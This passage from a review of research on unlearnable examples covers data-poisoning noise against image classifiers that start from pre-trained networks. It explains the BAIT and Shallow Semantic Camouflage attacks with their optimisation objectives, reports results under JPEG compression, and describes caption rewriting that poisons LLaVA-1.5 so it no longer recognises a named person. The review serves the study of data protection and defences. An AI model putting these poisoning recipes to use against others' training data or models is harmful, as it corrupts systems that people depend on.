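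They attribute this to a mismatch in spatial frequency. Natural images have most of their energy in smooth, large-scale variation, which pre-trained shallow layers learned to respond to. The noise has more of its energy in fine detail than the images do, so these layers pass on relatively little of it. Wang and colleagues call this semantic filtering.

They tested the idea by strengthening the filter. During pre-training on CIFAR-100, they attached small extra classifiers to the shallow layers, which forced those layers to carry more information about the classes. With ordinary pre-training and frozen early layers, the victim reached 57.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under error-minimising noise. With the extra classifiers, accuracy rose to 66.5% at their lowest weight and 80.6% at their highest. This increase supports the explanation, though the extra training may also have improved the early features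 in other ways.

The filter is much weaker against an attacker who knows the weights. When Wang and colleagues optimised noise using the victim's pre-trained weights, their best version reduced accuracy to 28.2% with the two shallow blocks frozen. When the victim started from different weights, accuracy was at least 45%. They consider it unrealistic for an attacker to know the weights, but many people use the same few public extractors, so an attacker could make a good guess at which one the victim uses.

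### Tying the noise to wrong labels

*When Priors Backfire* proposes a method called BAIT, short for Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets. In error-minimising noise, the image and its noise both point to the correct label, so a pre-trained network can use either. BAIT sets them against each other while the attacker makes the noise. Let $x^i$ be an image of class i, $y^i$ its label, and $\delta^j$ the shared noise pattern of another class j:

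$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big)$$

The right-hand part models the victim, who trains on images with the noise and label of their own class. The left-hand part requires that a picture of a dog with the cat noise be classified as a cat, so the noise must be strong enough to outweigh the picture's own features. Wrong labels are used only at this stage, and the released dog pictures carry the dog noise and the label "dog".

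In each round, the attacker copies a pre-trained surrogate, trains the copy for one step, uses it to improve the noise, and then updates the original surrogate. The wrong targets become harder over time, starting with the class most easily confused with the true one, then random classes, and finally the least similar class. The victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.7% when the attacker used only the first stage and 14.4% with all three.

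The table shows how an ImageNet pre-trained ResNet-18 performed after all its weights were fine-tuned on noisy CIFAR-10, with and without JPEG compression. Lower JPEG quality discards more fine detail. GUE is an earlier method that models noise generation as a game between attacker and victim.

| Noise | No compression | Quality 90 | Quality 50 | Quality 20 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
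| None | 84.10 | 82.64 | 80.03 | 75.64 | 73.95 |
| Error-minimising | 61.82 | 68.22 | 69.91 | 74.18 | 74.46 |
| Separable noise from Yu and colleagues | 54.20 | 55.47 | 63.48 | 68.53 | 71.00 |
| GUE | 23.17 | 60.94 | 68.39 | 72.33 | 72.88 |
| BAIT | 14.40 | 15.91 | 17.12 | 27.48 | 68.08 |

The GUE row shows that pre-training alone was never a reliable defence, since this older noise reduced accuracy to 23.2%. But light compression removed most of GUE's effect, and the noise left a pre-trained ResNet-50 at 71.4% accuracy. BAIT lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 86.5% to 14.8% and remained effective under compression down to a quality of 20. A quality of 10 removed most of its effect, leaving accuracy only 6 points below that of clean images compressed in the same way, but compression this strong lowers accuracy on clean data by about 10 points.

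Using a pre-trained surrogate doesn't by itself explain BAIT's advantage. When Li, Xu and colleagues generated error-minimising noise with the same surrogate, accuracy fell only from 61.8% to 59.8%.

Like its predecessors, BAIT depends on controlling nearly all the data. When 90% of the images were noisy, accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 67.6% for training on only the clean 10%. BAIT also adds the same noise to every image in a class, which Huang and colleagues warn is easier to expose.

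BAIT appears to reduce performance only on the downstream task. Fine-tuning on its images lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, by 55.4 points, compared with 55.3 points from forgetting when the network was fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10.

### Making the noise resemble natural features

Wang and colleagues propose Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), which tries to get noise past the shallow layers instead of overpowering the content. The attacker trains a surrogate on noisy images with an additional penalty:

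$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\big\|G\big(g_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)-G\big(g_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_i)\big)\big\|_F^2\Big]$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the shallow part of the surrogate, and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the shallow part of a fixed reference network. G turns their outputs into a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places. The penalty is small when the noisy image produces the same combinations of responses in the surrogate as the clean image does in the reference network. The attacker then changes the noise to lower the surrogate's classification loss:

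$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The penalty is not part of this second step and affects the noise only indirectly. It keeps the surrogate's shallow layers close to natural ones, so the noise has to work through them.

In the main tests, the victim froze the first convolution and the first block of an ImageNet pre-trained ResNet-18 and trained the rest. SSC left accuracy at 33.0% on CIFAR-10, 24.4% on CIFAR-100 and 31.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. The best of seven earlier methods left it at 46.9%, 40.7% and 49.4%. Noise made with a ResNet-18 also reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 28.0% and 42.2% on three other pre-trained architectures. The strongest version of the pre-training with extra classifiers raised the victim's accuracy to 55.3%, so SSC weakens the filter but doesn't remove it.

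Wang and colleagues do not report testing SSC against image compression. Noise that resembles natural features might survive JPEG better than fine-grained noise, but this is a guess. They also leave BAIT out of their comparison. The two methods' CIFAR-10 figures, 14.4% and 33.0%, come from victims who trained differently, so they do not show which noise is stronger.

### No test on a wholly frozen extractor

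Neither BAIT nor SSC was tested in the setting that Lu and colleagues studied, where the victim trains only a linear head. In BAIT's main experiments, the victim updates the whole network. Li, Xu and colleagues also tried freezing one block at a time. Freezing either of the first two blocks raised accuracy under several older noises, and GUE lost much of its effect when the first block was frozen, but BAIT remained fairly effective. In SSC's experiments, the victims froze only early layers, so the noise could still corrupt the later ones.

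These results don't show how much BAIT or SSC would harm a linear head. Training on the noise can't corrupt the layers of a frozen extractor, which should limit the harm. But BAIT searches for patterns that make a pre-trained network predict another class, and such a pattern might also shift a frozen extractor's features. Running BAIT against Lu and colleagues' two extractors would show how much it harms a linear head on CIFAR-10.

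Both papers claim to be first. *When Priors Backfire* calls the behaviour of unlearnable examples on pre-trained models "unexplored" and its own work the first attempt to uncover the weakness. But Lu and colleagues had already measured the weakness in 2024, for both updated and frozen networks, and *When Priors Backfire* cites their paper as evidence that people commonly use pre-trained networks. Yu and colleagues had also proposed pre-trained features as a defence in 2021. Wang and colleagues claim, more narrowly, to have made the first systematic investigation across ways of training. The new contributions of 2026 are the comparison of many kinds of noise, the layer-by-layer experiments and the stronger attacks.

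### Changing the captions instead

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also build on pre-trained image encoders. Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel*, tested unlearnable examples on one such model, LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder. Their most effective method changes only the captions, replacing the name of the person shown with someone else's.

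After fine-tuning on 20 photographs of Donald Trump with ordinary captions, the model identified him in 96.5% of test images. With 20 rewritten captions that mentioned Joe Biden instead, it identified Trump in none. Three methods that add noise to the images, one of which also changes the text, left accuracy between 83% and 90%. In a second experiment with 11 pairs of celebrities, the rewritten captions reduced recognition to zero for ten pairs, while image noise alone left it at 98% or higher.

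This fits the finding that pre-trained networks resist image noise, and a false name in the caption doesn't have to pass through the image encoder. However, the attack works much like changing a label. Yi and colleagues aimed it at one person at a time and did not measure whether it lowers the model's general accuracy.
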